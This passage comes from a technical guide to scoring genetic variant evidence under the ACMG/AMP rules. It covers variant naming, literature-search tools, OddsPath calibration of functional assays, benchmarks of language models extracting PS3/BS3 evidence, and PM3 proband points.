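Setting the frequency cut-off takes a lot of knowledge about the disease. Oza and colleagues assumed that at most 1 person in 200 has recessive hearing loss. Because the disease is recessive, the share of gene copies with a damaging variant is the square root of 1/200, or about 7.1%. The most common cause, the GJB2 variant c.35delG, made up 7.2% of the copies in their patients. Multiplying the two percentages gives a cut-off of 0.5%. A variant more common than that would cause more hearing loss than there is, so the panel calls it benign.

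Then the panel looked up the known pathogenic variants near or above the limit and listed several of them as exceptions. A curator or a model that applies the 0.5% rule without these exceptions could classify a variant known to cause deafness as benign.

The panel also changed the combining rules. For recessive hearing loss, PVS1 and PM2_Supporting together are enough for likely pathogenic, and BS1 alone is enough for likely benign if no valid evidence conflicts with it. In a pilot on 51 variants, 19 changed category because of the new rules or because the laboratories had pooled their evidence.

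A model that relies on the 2018 article would give PM2 too much weight. Under the 2018 rules, a variant absent from the population databases received PM2 at moderate strength, and one with a frequency of 0.03% received PM2_Supporting. Under the revised rules, the first receives PM2_Supporting and the second does not qualify for PM2. The panel states the version it used in its recent entries. For example, ClinGen's *NM_004004.6(GJB2):c.2T>G (p.Met1Arg)* (2024) cites Version 2, which covers nine genes.

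The panel's entry, *NM_004004.5(GJB2):c.71G>A (p.Trp24Ter)* (ClinGen, 2019), lists four codes as met: PVS1, PM3_Very Strong, PS3 and BS1. It includes BS1 because the variant is fairly common in South Asia, on 137 of 30,782 chromosomes. The software returned "uncertain" because the evidence conflicted. The panel overrode that result and wrote that BS1 would not count towards the classification, but the entry still lists it as met. A tester who uses that list as an answer key would mark a model down for leaving BS1 out.

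The same entry's use of PS3 is also odd. The summary cites a paper for a knock-in mouse (one bred with the variant), which counts as strong evidence under the panel's rules. The note under the code cites the same paper but describes only a protein that gets stuck inside the cell. In ClinVar, one laboratory counted that paper as moderate evidence, and another found the experimental evidence conflicting or insufficient.

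### One variant, many names

Geneticists name variants by the rules of the Human Genome Variation Society (HGVS). A committee of the Human Genome Organisation now maintains these rules. *HGVS Nomenclature 2024* (Hart, Fokkema and colleagues) describes them as the de facto international standard for clinical reports, publications and databases. A full name starts with a reference sequence. In NM_004004.6:c.71G>A, NM_004004 is a transcript, an RNA copy of the gene, and .6 is its version.

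The same change has many other names. Those in the table come from the panel's entry and from ClinVar's *NM_004004.6(GJB2):c.71G>A (p.Trp24Ter)* (2014).

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| NM_004004.5:c.71G>A | An earlier version of the same transcript |
| ENST00000382848.4:c.71G>A | A transcript from Ensembl, the European gene catalogue |
| NC_000013.11:g.20189511C>T | Position on chromosome 13 in the current human reference genome, GRCh38 |
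| NC_000013.10:g.20763650C>T | Position in the older reference, GRCh37 |
| p.Trp24Ter, p.Trp24X, W24*, W24X | The effect on the protein |
| rs104894396 | Number in dbSNP, a US catalogue of variable positions |
| 17002 and CA172240 | ClinVar and Allele Registry numbers |

The genomic names have C>T instead of G>A because the cell reads GJB2 from the opposite strand of the DNA.

A cell can make several transcripts from one gene, and the same variant can be numbered differently on each. *Standardizing variant naming in literature with VariantValidator to increase diagnostic rates* (Freeman, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single change in SHANK3 that is c.3061A>C (p.Lys1021Gln) on one transcript and c.2815A>C (p.Lys939Gln) on another. HGVS now recommends the MANE Select transcript where appropriate. US and European databases chose these transcripts jointly.

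Older papers also number some variants differently. GJB2 has a run of six Gs at positions 30 to 35, and losing any one of them leaves the same sequence. HGVS rules place the loss at the last possible position, which gives c.35delG, but some papers from the 1990s use 30delG. Software that stores variants in the common VCF file format shifts such a deletion to the left instead.

The X in W24X is also left over from older notation. W is the one-letter symbol for tryptophan, and X used to mean a stop, as it still does in the symbol list in *Nomenclature for the description of mutations and other sequence variations* (Huret, 2008). In the standard one-letter code for amino acids, however, X means "any amino acid", as Danhorn (2018) pointed out on a software mailing list in *why the frameshift variants are represented with 'X' as the aminoacid change*. Under that code, W24X would be an unspecified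 missense variant.

Authors seldom give enough information to resolve these ambiguities. Freeman and colleagues, drawing on work with the journal *Genetics in Medicine*, report that more than 95% of submitted manuscripts need corrections to their variant names and fewer than 2% contain the complete set of names that HGVS requires.

### Software that translates and searches for names

VariantValidator checks a name against its reference sequence and returns the matching genomic, transcript and protein names. Mutalyzer is an older program for the same job. Their results can differ where the reference genome has an error. The GRCh37 reference for the gene NR2E3 has one base more than the transcript, so a person with the normal sequence appears to have a deletion. According to Freeman and colleagues, who develop VariantValidator and so have an interest in the comparison, their program reports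 no change in the transcript, while Mutalyzer returned c.951+1del. A deletion at that position, right next to an exon, would make a curator consider PVS1, which is worth up to eight points, for a variant the person does not have.

Neither program finds papers. *Recent advances of automated methods for searching and extracting genomic variant information* explains that PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, matches keywords and does not add a variant's other names to a search. LitVar does include other names. It recognises variant names in PubMed abstracts and open-access articles, converts them to rs numbers and returns every article with the rs number that matches the query.

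Even a search engine of this kind can miss many documents. In *Variomes*, the developers of a competitor to LitVar compared their engine with it on ten variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2. Together the two engines found 68 documents. Both found 34 of these, Variomes alone found 28, and LitVar alone found six. Two of those six mentioned the variant only in the title of a cited work, and LitVar had matched the wrong variant in the other four. Variomes therefore missed nothing clearly relevant on these queries, but ten is a small sample.

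### Microsoft's Evidence Aggregator

*Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model on both finding papers and extracting the cases from them. The team built the tool at Microsoft with rare-disease analysts from several institutions. The user enters a gene, and the tool returns a table with one row for each person reported to have a variant in that gene. It doesn't assign evidence codes.

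The work has three stages:

1. **Selecting papers.** The program searches PubMed for the gene and keeps open-access articles whose licences allow data mining. A keyword filter and a language model each judge the title and abstract. If they disagree, the model judges again and breaks the tie.
2. **Finding people and variants.** The model reads the full text, and then reads each table separately. Fixed rules convert the variant names to HGVS form and Mutalyzer checks them. The model then links each variant to the people who have it.
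3. **Extracting details.** For each person the model records the symptoms, the type of variant, how it was inherited and whether one or both gene copies have it. The program adds population frequencies from the database gnomAD.

Most of the tests used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced. The developers tuned the tool to miss as little as possible, so it also returns some irrelevant results.

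To build an answer key, the team drew 45 genes at random from those whose link to disease ClinGen rated moderate, limited or unknown. They reviewed 4,401 PubMed results by hand and judged 392 relevant, but only 133 of these were open access under a suitable licence. From 41 of the papers they recorded 224 observations, each pairing a person with a variant. They developed the tool on 70% of the genes and tested it on the rest, running it five times.

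| Task | Found, of what the key contains (recall) | Correct, of what the tool returned (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers | 97% | 83% |
| Variants in those papers | 95% | 82% |
| Person and variant together | 78% | 77% |

The abstract gives 92% for variants instead of 95%. The last row is lower because the tool often found the variant but missed the person or linked the two wrongly. The tool matched the key on the number of affected gene copies for 92% of observations, on the type of variant for 89% and on inheritance for 77%. It matched on symptoms for 86%, but the team compared only broad groups, such as the affected organ system.

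These scores use an answer key that the team corrected after seeing the tool's answers. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each answer checked 470 points on which the tool and the original hand-made key consistently disagreed, and sided with the tool on 235. Because they reviewed only disagreements, they would have missed any error that the key and the tool shared.

Eight analysts then used the tool on unsolved patient cases. Each worked for an hour without it and, on another day, an hour with it. The average time per case fell 34%, from 27.2 to 17.9 minutes, and the number of papers they read rose from 2.5 to 6.0. Because everyone had the tool in the second session, some of the gain may have come from practice. Two of the eight were authors of the study. Nobody knew the answers to the cases, so the study could not measure whether the analysts were right more often with the tool. All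 eight wanted to use it frequently, but only a little over half rated their trust in it positively, and most said they would double-check its output.

### How a failed search shows up in the codes

If a search returns the wrong variant, the classification can include codes that don't apply. An rs number marks a position and can cover more than one change. The rs number for p.Trp24Ter also covers c.71G>C, which replaces tryptophan with serine (p.Trp24Ser), according to the variant database GeneBe. If a curator or a model confuses the two, the missense variant can get PVS1, worth eight points, when the software prediction alone would give it PP3, worth one. Patients with one variant can also be counted toward PM3 for the other. Each code would still be backed by a real paper, so a reviewer would have to open the paper to notice the error.

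A missed paper lowers the strength of a code or removes it. Suppose a missense variant in a hearing loss gene meets PP3, and four papers each report one patient who carries it in trans with a pathogenic variant. Under the panel's rules, four such patients support PM3_Very Strong, and the total of 9 points makes the variant likely pathogenic. With one paper missing, three patients support only PM3_Strong, so the total falls to 5 and the variant becomes a VUS.

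Paywalls cause the largest loss for the Evidence Aggregator. Its 97% recall applies only to the papers it could legally read. If it did equally well on all 133 of those, it would return about a third of the 392 relevant papers, and a better model would not change that. Some tools fall back on the abstract when the full text is closed, which risks a code that is too strong. An abstract may report that an experiment confirmed a variant is damaging without giving the number of controls, and a model may then record PS3 at its default strength.

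Evidence outside the running text is easy to miss, even in an open paper. *Sequence variants in genes causing nonsyndromic hearing loss in a Pakistani cohort* reports p.Trp24Ter in a table, as "p.[Trp24*];[Trp24*]" for two patients and together with p.Trp77* for a third. A search for the exact text "p.Trp24Ter" would find none of them, and the third is the kind of patient counted under PM3. Family trees are usually drawings, so a model that reads only the text may find that a variant "segregated with the disease" but not in how many relatives. For dominant hearing loss, the panel requires two affected relatives for supporting strength, four for moderate and five for strong. The tool variant2literature extracts variants from figures as well as tables, according to *PubMed and Beyond*. Supplementary files are a separate download, so a pipeline that fetches only the article misses the patients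 listed there.

Missing evidence usually moves the total towards zero, and so towards uncertain significance, which is also the right label for a variant that nobody has studied. But missing a paper with benign evidence, such as a family whose affected members lack the variant, leaves the total too high. In ClinGen's software, curators enter each article by its PubMed number and attach it to a code, so a reviewer can check every paper the curator used, but the record doesn't show which papers the search missed.

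## Scoring laboratory experiments: PS3 and BS3

The most persuasive part of a paper on a variant is often an experiment in which researchers make the altered protein in cells, measure what it does and compare it with the normal protein. Under PS3 and BS3, such experiments are strong evidence by default, but Richards and colleagues left curators to judge which tests were "well-established" enough for the codes to apply. Laboratories disagreed about this, and so did ClinGen's expert panels, whose choices Kanavy, McNulty and colleagues (2019) compared in *Comparative analysis of functional assay evidence use*.

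Brnich and colleagues removed the default strength for experimental evidence. A curator now starts by giving an experiment no weight, and raises its strength only as far as the performance of the assay (the laboratory test) on variants of known status justifies. The variant's own result determines only whether the evidence points toward pathogenic or benign. Language models judge this direction much better than strength, largely because a paper on one variant may contain little about how the assay performed on known variants.

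### The four steps

1. The curator works out how the gene causes the disease. A variant may take away the protein's activity (loss of function), give it too much activity or a new one (gain of function), or produce a faulty protein that interferes with the normal one (a dominant-negative effect). Some genes cause different diseases in different ways, so an assay that suits one disease may be useless for another.
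2. The curator decides which general classes of assay could show that mechanism. Many laboratories put a cDNA into cells, a copy of the gene without the stretches that splicing removes. This can show what an amino acid change does to the protein, but it can't show whether the variant disrupts splicing. It can also make the cells produce so much protein that a defect disappears.
3. The curator checks the specific assay, as one laboratory ran it, and sets the highest strength it can support.
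4. The curator applies the result for the variant: PS3 if it is abnormal in a way that fits the disease mechanism, BS3 if it is normal. An intermediate result needs more thought, because the variant may cause a milder disease or the assay may miss part of what the protein does.

The third step uses two kinds of control. Experimental controls are the normal protein and a version with no function, which mark the two ends of the scale. Validation controls are variants already known to be pathogenic or benign, and they show whether the assay can tell the two apart. Their classifications must not depend on functional evidence, or the validation would be circular.

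| What is known about the assay | Highest strength |
|---|---|
| No normal or no abnormal experimental control, or no repeat measurements | No code, unless the assay's range and thresholds are extremely well understood |
| Experimental controls and repeats, but 10 or fewer validation controls | Supporting |
| A long-accepted type of assay or a commercial kit, without documented controls for this use of it | Supporting |
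| At least 11 validation controls, some pathogenic and some benign, but no formal statistics | Moderate |
| Enough validation controls for a formal calculation | Whatever the calculation gives, up to very strong for PS3 and strong for BS3 |

The strength of the evidence does not depend on the type of assay or the laboratory's reputation. Evidence from a certified clinical laboratory gets no extra weight, and Brnich and colleagues ask panels not to cap the strength of a whole class of assays. The hearing loss panel's rules do not fit well with that advice, since they rate evidence from a mouse model as strong and evidence from a dye test as moderate.

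When several assays agree, the curator uses the strength of the best-validated one and does not add their strengths together. Brnich and colleagues could not agree on whether two supporting results from different kinds of assay should count as one moderate result, because it is very hard to prove that two assays measure independent things. If the results conflict, the curator uses the better-validated assay that is closer to the disease mechanism, or neither if the assays are equally good.

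BS3 needs extra care because a normal result may only mean that the experiment tested the wrong function. For example, an enzyme can still break down one substance normally after losing its ability to bind another.

### OddsPath for an assay

For an assay, the OddsPath compares the share of pathogenic variants among all the validation controls with their share among the controls that gave a particular result:

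OddsPath = [P2 × (1 − P1)] / [(1 − P2) × P1]

P1 is the proportion of pathogenic variants among all the controls. P2 is the same proportion among only the controls with an abnormal result (for PS3) or a normal result (for BS3). If an assay read every control correctly, P2 would be 1 for PS3 and 0 for BS3, making the odds infinite or zero. Brnich and colleagues therefore add one imaginary misread variant to each result group, to allow for the chance that the assay will misread the next variant.

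The cut-offs come from the odds that Tavtigian and colleagues assigned to each strength of evidence. The last column applies the formula to an assay that classifies all its controls correctly and has at least one control of the other kind.

| OddsPath | Code and strength | Controls needed with perfect readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above 350 | PS3_Very Strong | 351 benign |
| Above 18.7 | PS3 | 19 benign |
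| Above 4.3 | PS3_Moderate | 5 benign |
| Above 2.1 | PS3_Supporting | 3 benign |
| 0.48 to 2.1 | No code | – |
| Below 0.48 | BS3_Supporting | 3 pathogenic |
| Below 0.23 | BS3_Moderate | 5 pathogenic |
| Below 0.053 | BS3 | 19 pathogenic |

Five controls of each kind would thus be enough for moderate strength in both directions if the assay classified all ten correctly. Brnich and colleagues allowed for one control with an unclear result, so their simpler rule requires 11 controls.

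Even an OddsPath above 350 can't make a variant pathogenic by itself. Brnich and colleagues require at least one other type of evidence.

### The BRCA2–PALB2 assay worked through

The BRCA2 protein must bind another protein, PALB2, to help cells repair broken DNA. In *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*, researchers in Copenhagen tested 54 uncertain variants in the part of BRCA2 that binds PALB2. For each variant, they edited cells in a dish so that some carried it and others carried a harmless change at nearly the same place. They measured the ratio of variant cells to harmless-change cells on day 2 and day 12. They called a variant deleterious if the ratio fell to a quarter of its day 2 value or less, and neutral if it stayed above half.

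The assay correctly classified all 23 controls, of which 14 were pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 9 were benign or likely benign. P1, the proportion of controls that were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, is 14/23, or 0.609.

For an abnormal result, the group contains the 14 pathogenic controls and one imaginary benign variant, which makes P2 14/15, or 0.933:

OddsPath = (0.933 × 0.391) / (0.067 × 0.609) = 9

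For a normal result, the group contains the 9 benign controls and one imaginary pathogenic variant, so P2 is 1/10:

OddsPath = (0.1 × 0.391) / (0.9 × 0.609) = 0.071

Nine lies between 4.3 and 18.7, which gives PS3_Moderate. The benign figure lies between 0.053 and 0.23, which gives BS3_Moderate.

When every reading is correct, the rest of the formula cancels out, so the first answer equals the number of benign controls and the second is 1 divided by the number of pathogenic ones. The strength of PS3 then depends entirely on the benign controls. An assay that reported every variant as abnormal would get all the pathogenic controls right, so only benign controls could reveal the error. The Copenhagen researchers would need 19 controls of each kind to use both codes at full strength.

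Cells carrying any of three changes at the protein's 31st amino acid, tryptophan, died out, about as clear a result as the assay can give. Because the assay was rated moderate, each variant got only 2 points for PS3. Each also got at most 1 point for rarity and lost 1 because the panel's chosen software predicted no effect, so all three stayed uncertain. Strong PS3 would have brought the total to 4 at most, still short of the 6 needed for likely pathogenic. BS3_Moderate was worth −2, which was enough for likely benign under the researchers' cut-offs, and 45 of the 54 variants received that classification.

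A curator could also question the controls. Few variants in the binding region have a settled classification, so 13 of the 23 controls came from a different part of the protein. The researchers note that specialists in two surveys had recommended calibrating an assay separately for each part. With only the ten controls from the binding region, the OddsPath would be 5 for pathogenic evidence and 0.2 for benign evidence, both still just within the moderate range. But only two of those ten, one pathogenic and one benign, are missense variants, and Brnich and colleagues want controls of the same type as the variants under test.

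### When the controls run out

Benign controls are often scarce because harmless missense variants in rare-disease genes are seldom studied, and so seldom classified. *Functional profiling of 2,193 ASS1 missense variants* measured how the variants affect an enzyme whose loss causes citrullinemia type I, an inherited metabolic disease. It tested 56 variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, but only four that ClinVar listed as benign or likely benign. None of the four benign variants reduced the enzyme's function, and 34 of the 56 pathogenic ones did. When an assay misses some of the pathogenic controls, the OddsPath is the number of benign controls multiplied by the share of pathogenic controls it detected, which here is 4 × 34/56, or 2.43. The experiment therefore gives only supporting evidence, worth one point, despite its size.

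Even the controls that do exist may be spread over several papers. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* (Burdon, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClinGen's glaucoma panel assessed experiments on CYP1B1, the most common known cause of glaucoma in infants. The panel found 18 reports covering 56 variants seen in patients. It first used its own rules, without PS3 or BS3, to decide which variants were clear enough to serve as controls. Then it pooled controls from different papers wherever the laboratories had used the same method, including the same type of cell and the same DNA to carry the gene into it.

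The panel accepted two assays, both at supporting strength. One measures how well the enzyme processes the hormone estradiol in material from yeast cells, and two papers had used it. One paper tested two pathogenic and two benign controls, which alone would give an OddsPath of 2.0, just below the cut-off of 2.1. The other paper added one benign control, which raised the OddsPath to 3.0. The panel also had to get measurements for the normal versions of the enzyme from one of the authors, because the published paper did not include them. So neither paper alone contains enough data to justify the code by the panel's method.

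Brnich and colleagues' simpler rule allows supporting strength, with no calculation, for a properly run assay with ten or fewer validation controls. A curator who used that rule on the first yeast paper could reasonably record PS3_Supporting, while one who calculated the OddsPath would record nothing.

Other CYP1B1 assays failed for different reasons. Some papers lacked repeat measurements or a negative control, and some did not name the DNA vector or the version of the normal protein used. Three papers had a combined 11 pathogenic and 3 benign controls, which gave an OddsPath of 3.0 based on the number of controls alone, but the benign controls' readings overlapped with those of the pathogenic ones. Laboratories also got different results for the same variant. One group measured 10% of normal estradiol activity for the benign variant p.Glu229Lys, and another measured 170%. The panel ruled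 out BS3 for the gene because nobody knows which of the many substances the enzyme acts on matters for glaucoma.

Burdon and colleagues' article gives two different strengths for the same assay. One passage describes its OddsPath of 3.0 as suitable for moderate strength, but the summary table lists it as supporting, which is what the cut-offs give. The panel rejected the assay anyway because its results varied too much.

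### GPT-4 and the problem of repeat runs

The genetics laboratory of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, ran the first careful test of a language model on this kind of evidence. *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models*, by Aronson, Machini and colleagues, describes runs on several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 between December 2023 and February 2024. The work later appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*. The models are now well out of date, but the finding about repeat runs is still interesting.

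The team developed its prompts on 45 variant–paper pairs and tested them on another 72, which geneticists or genetic counsellors had labelled by hand. The team first asked the model whether the paper contained functional evidence about the variant. If the answer was no, the program repeated the prompt with other names for the variant. If the answer was yes, the team used another prompt to ask whether the evidence was pathogenic, benign, intermediate or inconclusive, but did not ask how strong it was. The model received the text and tables but no figures or supplements, and the team left out papers where the evidence appeared only there.

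The main results come from 20 runs of GPT-4 Turbo, five on each of four days. Across these runs, the model detected functional evidence in 867 of the 940 cases where the experts had found it, a sensitivity of 92.2%, and 95.6% of its positive classifications were correct. The table shows how it then sorted the 867 cases.

| Model's answer | Experts: pathogenic | Experts: intermediate or inconclusive | Experts: benign |
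|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 233 | 82 | 0 |
| Intermediate or inconclusive | 26 | 304 | 21 |
| Benign | 0 | 47 | 154 |

The model answered "pathogenic" 315 times and was right 233 times, a positive predictive value of 74.0%. The value for "benign" was 76.6%. It never mistook benign evidence for pathogenic evidence or the reverse. Its typical mistake was to call an unclear experiment pathogenic or benign, which it did in 129 of 433 cases (30%). In a classification, each of those mistakes would add a PS3 or BS3 where the curator should record no code. The 867 judgements come from repeated runs on the same papers, so they include only about 13 distinct papers with pathogenic evidence and about nine with benign evidence.

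The model's answers changed between runs, although the team had expected one run to be enough. They had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero and fixed the random seed. Across the 20 runs, the predictive value had a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points for pathogenic evidence and 8.6 for benign, so a laboratory that tested the model once might have seen a figure in the low eighties or the high sixties.

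Results also varied from day to day in December and January before stabilizing after 22 January. The team could not be sure why. On 18 January they had updated the software that connects to the model and begun using a fixed random seed, and Aronson and colleagues accept that ordinary variation between runs might explain the earlier shifts. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI “Drift” and “Nondeterminism” Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications* warns that a developer who runs a test set once and then puts the tool into practice could endanger patients. The team judged its own prompts good enough to help prioritize articles for reading, but not to make decisions.

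### VarLitBench and the question of strength

A more recent benchmark tests the strength of evidence as well as its direction. Its first version tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which answers directly, and o4-mini, which works through intermediate steps before answering. *VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, has the same two tasks and the same figures for those models, and adds Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

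The reference answers come from ClinGen's curators. The researchers took variants with functional evidence in ClinGen's records and used a language model to extract the article numbers, the codes with their strengths, and the reasons from the curators' comments. This produced 1,058 abstracts for one task and 466 variant–paper pairs for the other.

For the abstracts, each model had to decide whether a study reported an experiment on specific variants. The published rates imply that exactly half of the abstracts did. The prompt told the models to say yes when in doubt. gpt-4o-mini accepted 90% of the relevant abstracts and o4-mini 88%, but they also accepted 41% and 35% of the irrelevant ones. Relevant papers are rarer in a real search, so false positives would make up more of the results. If one abstract in ten were relevant, nearly four out of five that o4-mini accepted would be false positives.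 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest F1 score, which combines recall and precision, but its 0.792 was barely above the 0.791 implied by o4-mini's rates.

When given a full paper, the model had to find the variant before judging the evidence. The researchers wanted it to give up rather than guess, because crediting a result to the wrong variant is a dangerous error. gpt-4o-mini failed to find the variant in 121 papers (26%) and o4-mini in 137 (30%).

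Better models may close much of that gap. Murugan's *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models* describes a test at Baylor College of Medicine in which 268 of 281 papers contained the variant. o4-mini found it in 250 of them and GPT-5 in 263. A 1998 paper in the test, on the cholesterol-receptor gene LDLR, calls the variant p.Asp482His "D461H" because its numbering leaves out 21 amino acids that the cell trims off the protein. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. Claude Sonnet 4 listed D461H among the possible names but still reported that the variant was absent. The two tests used different papers and different rules for a match, so o4-mini's higher score at Baylor doesn't mean that the ClinGen papers were badly labelled.

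### Direction, compared with always answering PS3

When o4-mini found the variant and gave a direction, the direction was right 96.3% of the time. But most of the answers in the key are PS3, so always answering PS3 would also be right most of the time. The counts in this table are calculated from the benchmark's published rates.

| | gpt-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Variant found | 339 | 323 |
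| Gave a direction | 337 | 296 |
| PS3 in the answer key | 302 | 267 |
| BS3 in the answer key | 35 | 29 |
| BS3 cases answered correctly | 13 (37%) | 24 (83%) |
| Accuracy on direction | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy if it had always answered PS3 | 89.6% | 90.2% |

Always answering PS3, without reading the paper, would have scored about 90%. gpt-4o-mini scored only three points higher and misclassified 22 of the 35 BS3 cases as PS3, so its results were close to that baseline. o4-mini scored six points above the baseline and did distinguish between the codes, getting 24 of 29 BS3 cases right. With so few cases, though, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. The F1 score hides poor performance on BS3 even more than accuracy does. On VarLitBench, o4-mini had the highest F1 of the four models, including both Claude models, at 0.979, but always answering PS3 would have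 scored 0.948.

o4-mini's accuracy also owes something to its caution, since it declined to give a direction for 27 of the papers in which it had found the variant. Of all 466 pairs, it gave the right direction for 285 (61%), while gpt-4o-mini did so for 312 (67%). It gave a wrong direction 11 times, against 25 for gpt-4o-mini. A curator who has to check the output would probably prefer o4-mini, because a blank sends them back to the paper and a wrong code may not.

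The benchmark also leaves out the cases where direction is hardest to judge. Every pair comes from a variant for which ClinGen's curators had recorded functional evidence, so the answer is always PS3 or BS3. Nearly three-quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's sorting mistakes in Boston concerned evidence that the experts had labelled intermediate or inconclusive, a kind that curators often encounter.

### Strength, compared with a guess

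When the models had to choose a strength (supporting, moderate, strong or very strong), gpt-4o-mini got both the direction and the strength right for 121 of 337 pairs (35.9%) and o4-mini for 100 of 296 (33.8%).

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret because some strengths are more common than others. A better measure is the model's accuracy on each of the four strengths, averaged. A program that always gave the same strength would score 25%, since it would be right every time for one strength and never for the other three. gpt-4o-mini scored 26% and o4-mini 28%. On this evidence, neither model could usefully tell the strengths apart, although o4-mini could usually tell damage from normal function.

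According to VarLitBench, judging the strength of the evidence remained difficult for all four models, including the Claude models. The Claude models did write the best summaries of the evidence, as scored by another language model that compared them with the curators' own notes. A model that summarizes an experiment well may still misjudge its strength, so a reviewer has to check the strength separately even when the summary is convincing.

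### Why strength is harder than direction

Researchers usually set out to show the direction of a result, and they state it plainly. Its strength as evidence depends on what else they tested, and many had no reason to run those extra tests. A biochemist who wants to know how a variant harms an enzyme needs to compare it with the normal enzyme, but doesn't need to test five benign variants. Brnich and colleagues expected that many older papers would fall short for this reason, but that good ones would still qualify as supporting evidence.

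If the paper includes controls, they may be in a supplement or a figure. Before counting a tested variant as a control, someone has to look up its classification and check that it did not rest on functional evidence. Classifications can also change after publication. A variant that was uncertain when it was tested may since have been classified as benign, which adds a benign control to the assay and can raise the strength of its evidence. A model that reads only the paper can't know about such changes.

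The correct strength may also depend on a panel's rules. *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations* gives the rules of ClinGen's panel for RASopathies, a group of developmental disorders. An abnormal result in one approved assay earns PS3_Supporting, and abnormal results in two different assays earn PS3_Moderate, the highest strength the panel allows. The panel does not allow BS3, because well-known pathogenic variants have looked normal in these assays under some conditions. A model that answered "strong" because an assay for one of these genes was very well validated would be following Brnich and colleagues correctly but breaking the panel's rules.

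This affects the benchmark as well as the models. Panels assign each code one strength, which may be based on several papers, but in the benchmark the models must determine it from one. Some of their errors could therefore be disagreements about which rules apply, and a model probably can't match the answer key perfectly from a single paper. These problems seem unlikely to explain scores so close to those from always giving the same answer.

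Some automated tools also use a different definition of strength. The first version of the benchmark's accompanying pipeline, which combines evidence from several papers, told the model to answer "strong" when two or more papers agreed and had used independent, well-validated assays. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but Brnich and colleagues could not agree on this kind of combining. The rule-based program in *Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1* searches a database of variants that software has extracted from the literature, applies PS3 if any paper mentions the variant, and sets the strength by the number of papers. The rule, as its developers describe it, does not consider the assay's controls, so a much-cited variant with poor experiments would receive stronger evidence than a rare one with a single excellent assay. Such an error can move a variant from uncertain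 to likely pathogenic.

A more promising approach is to settle an assay's strength once and let everyone look it up, as the glaucoma panel did for CYP1B1. Its two accepted assays now have a fixed strength and a fixed threshold, under 20% of the matching normal enzyme's activity. To score a new result from either assay, a model only has to extract the method's name and the measured activity. The hearing loss tool in *OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) works partly this way, checking a hand-made list of assays before consulting a language model.

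Experiments that test thousands of variants at once suit this approach best because their results come as data files with many controls. *Evaluating MAVE Functional Assays* describes MaveMD, a website that displays these results with their clinical calibration and exports them in a form that fits the ACMG/AMP codes. *ClinGen AVE Functional Data Working Group* describes a ClinGen group that works on calibrating assays and helping panels use this kind of data.

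A finer-grained method may replace OddsPath, which sorts results into broad groups, so a variant that barely crosses the threshold gets the same evidence strength as one with no function left. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (2026) criticises OddsPath for ignoring the full spread of scores, and describes a calibration that gives each measurement between −8 and +8 points. Curators and models reading a paper would then no longer choose the evidence strength themselves. Small older studies have too few controls for any calibration, so when a model finds sound experimental controls and few known variants in one of them, the safest answer is "supporting".

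## Scoring patients and families: PM3, PS4, PS2, PP1 and PP4

Many papers on a variant describe people rather than experiments: a patient with two variants in the same gene, a hospital's list of unrelated cases, a child whose parents lack the variant, or a family with several affected relatives. Curators set the strength of this evidence mostly by counting, and the hard part is deciding which patients count and under which code.

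In a recessive disease, a patient with a variant on each copy of the gene usually counts toward PM3. In a dominant disease, an affected carrier counts toward PS4. If neither parent has the variant, PS2 or PM6 applies. Relatives supply evidence for PP1 or BS4, and an illness that points to one gene supports PP4. Researchers have tested language models specifically on PM3 and PS4, but not on new mutations or family inheritance.

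### PM3: a second variant on the other copy

In a patient with a recessive disease, both copies of the gene must be damaged. If one copy has a known pathogenic variant, a rare variant on the other copy is a good candidate for what damaged it. If both variants are on the same copy, the other copy may be intact, and the case provides very little evidence about the rare variant. The curator therefore needs to know the phase, meaning which copy each variant is on.

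Testing the parents usually determines the phase. If the mother carries one variant and the father the other, the two are in trans. Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024*, also accept indirect methods, such as DNA reads that link a variant to a marker inherited from a known parent. They warn curators not to apply PM3 to two variants that usually occur together in the population, unless a test has shown that they are in trans.

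ClinGen's 2019 recommendation gives each unrelated proband a number of points:

| Second variant | Confirmed in trans | Phase unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 1 | 0.5 |
| Likely pathogenic | 1 | 0.25 |
| The same variant on both copies (homozygous) | 0.5, with a maximum of 1 from all such patients | – |
| Rare, of uncertain significance | 0.25, with a maximum of 0.5 from all such patients | 0 |

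A total of 0.5 proband points gives PM3_Supporting, 1 gives PM3 at its default moderate strength, 2 gives PM3_Strong and 4 gives PM3_Very Strong. The points that decide the variant's classification are on a different scale. PM3_Strong takes 2 proband points but adds 4 points to the classification total, so a model that adds the proband points directly to that total will count only half the evidence.

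Homozygous patients count for less under PM3 because they have often inherited the same long stretch of DNA from both parents. Any other variant on that stretch is then also on both copies and could be the real cause. When a patient has two different variants, both must be rare. ClinGen's panel for severe combined immunodeficiency requires each to meet the PM2 frequency limit, but it considers possible founder variants above that limit case by case (*The ClinGen Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease Variant Curation Expert Panel*).

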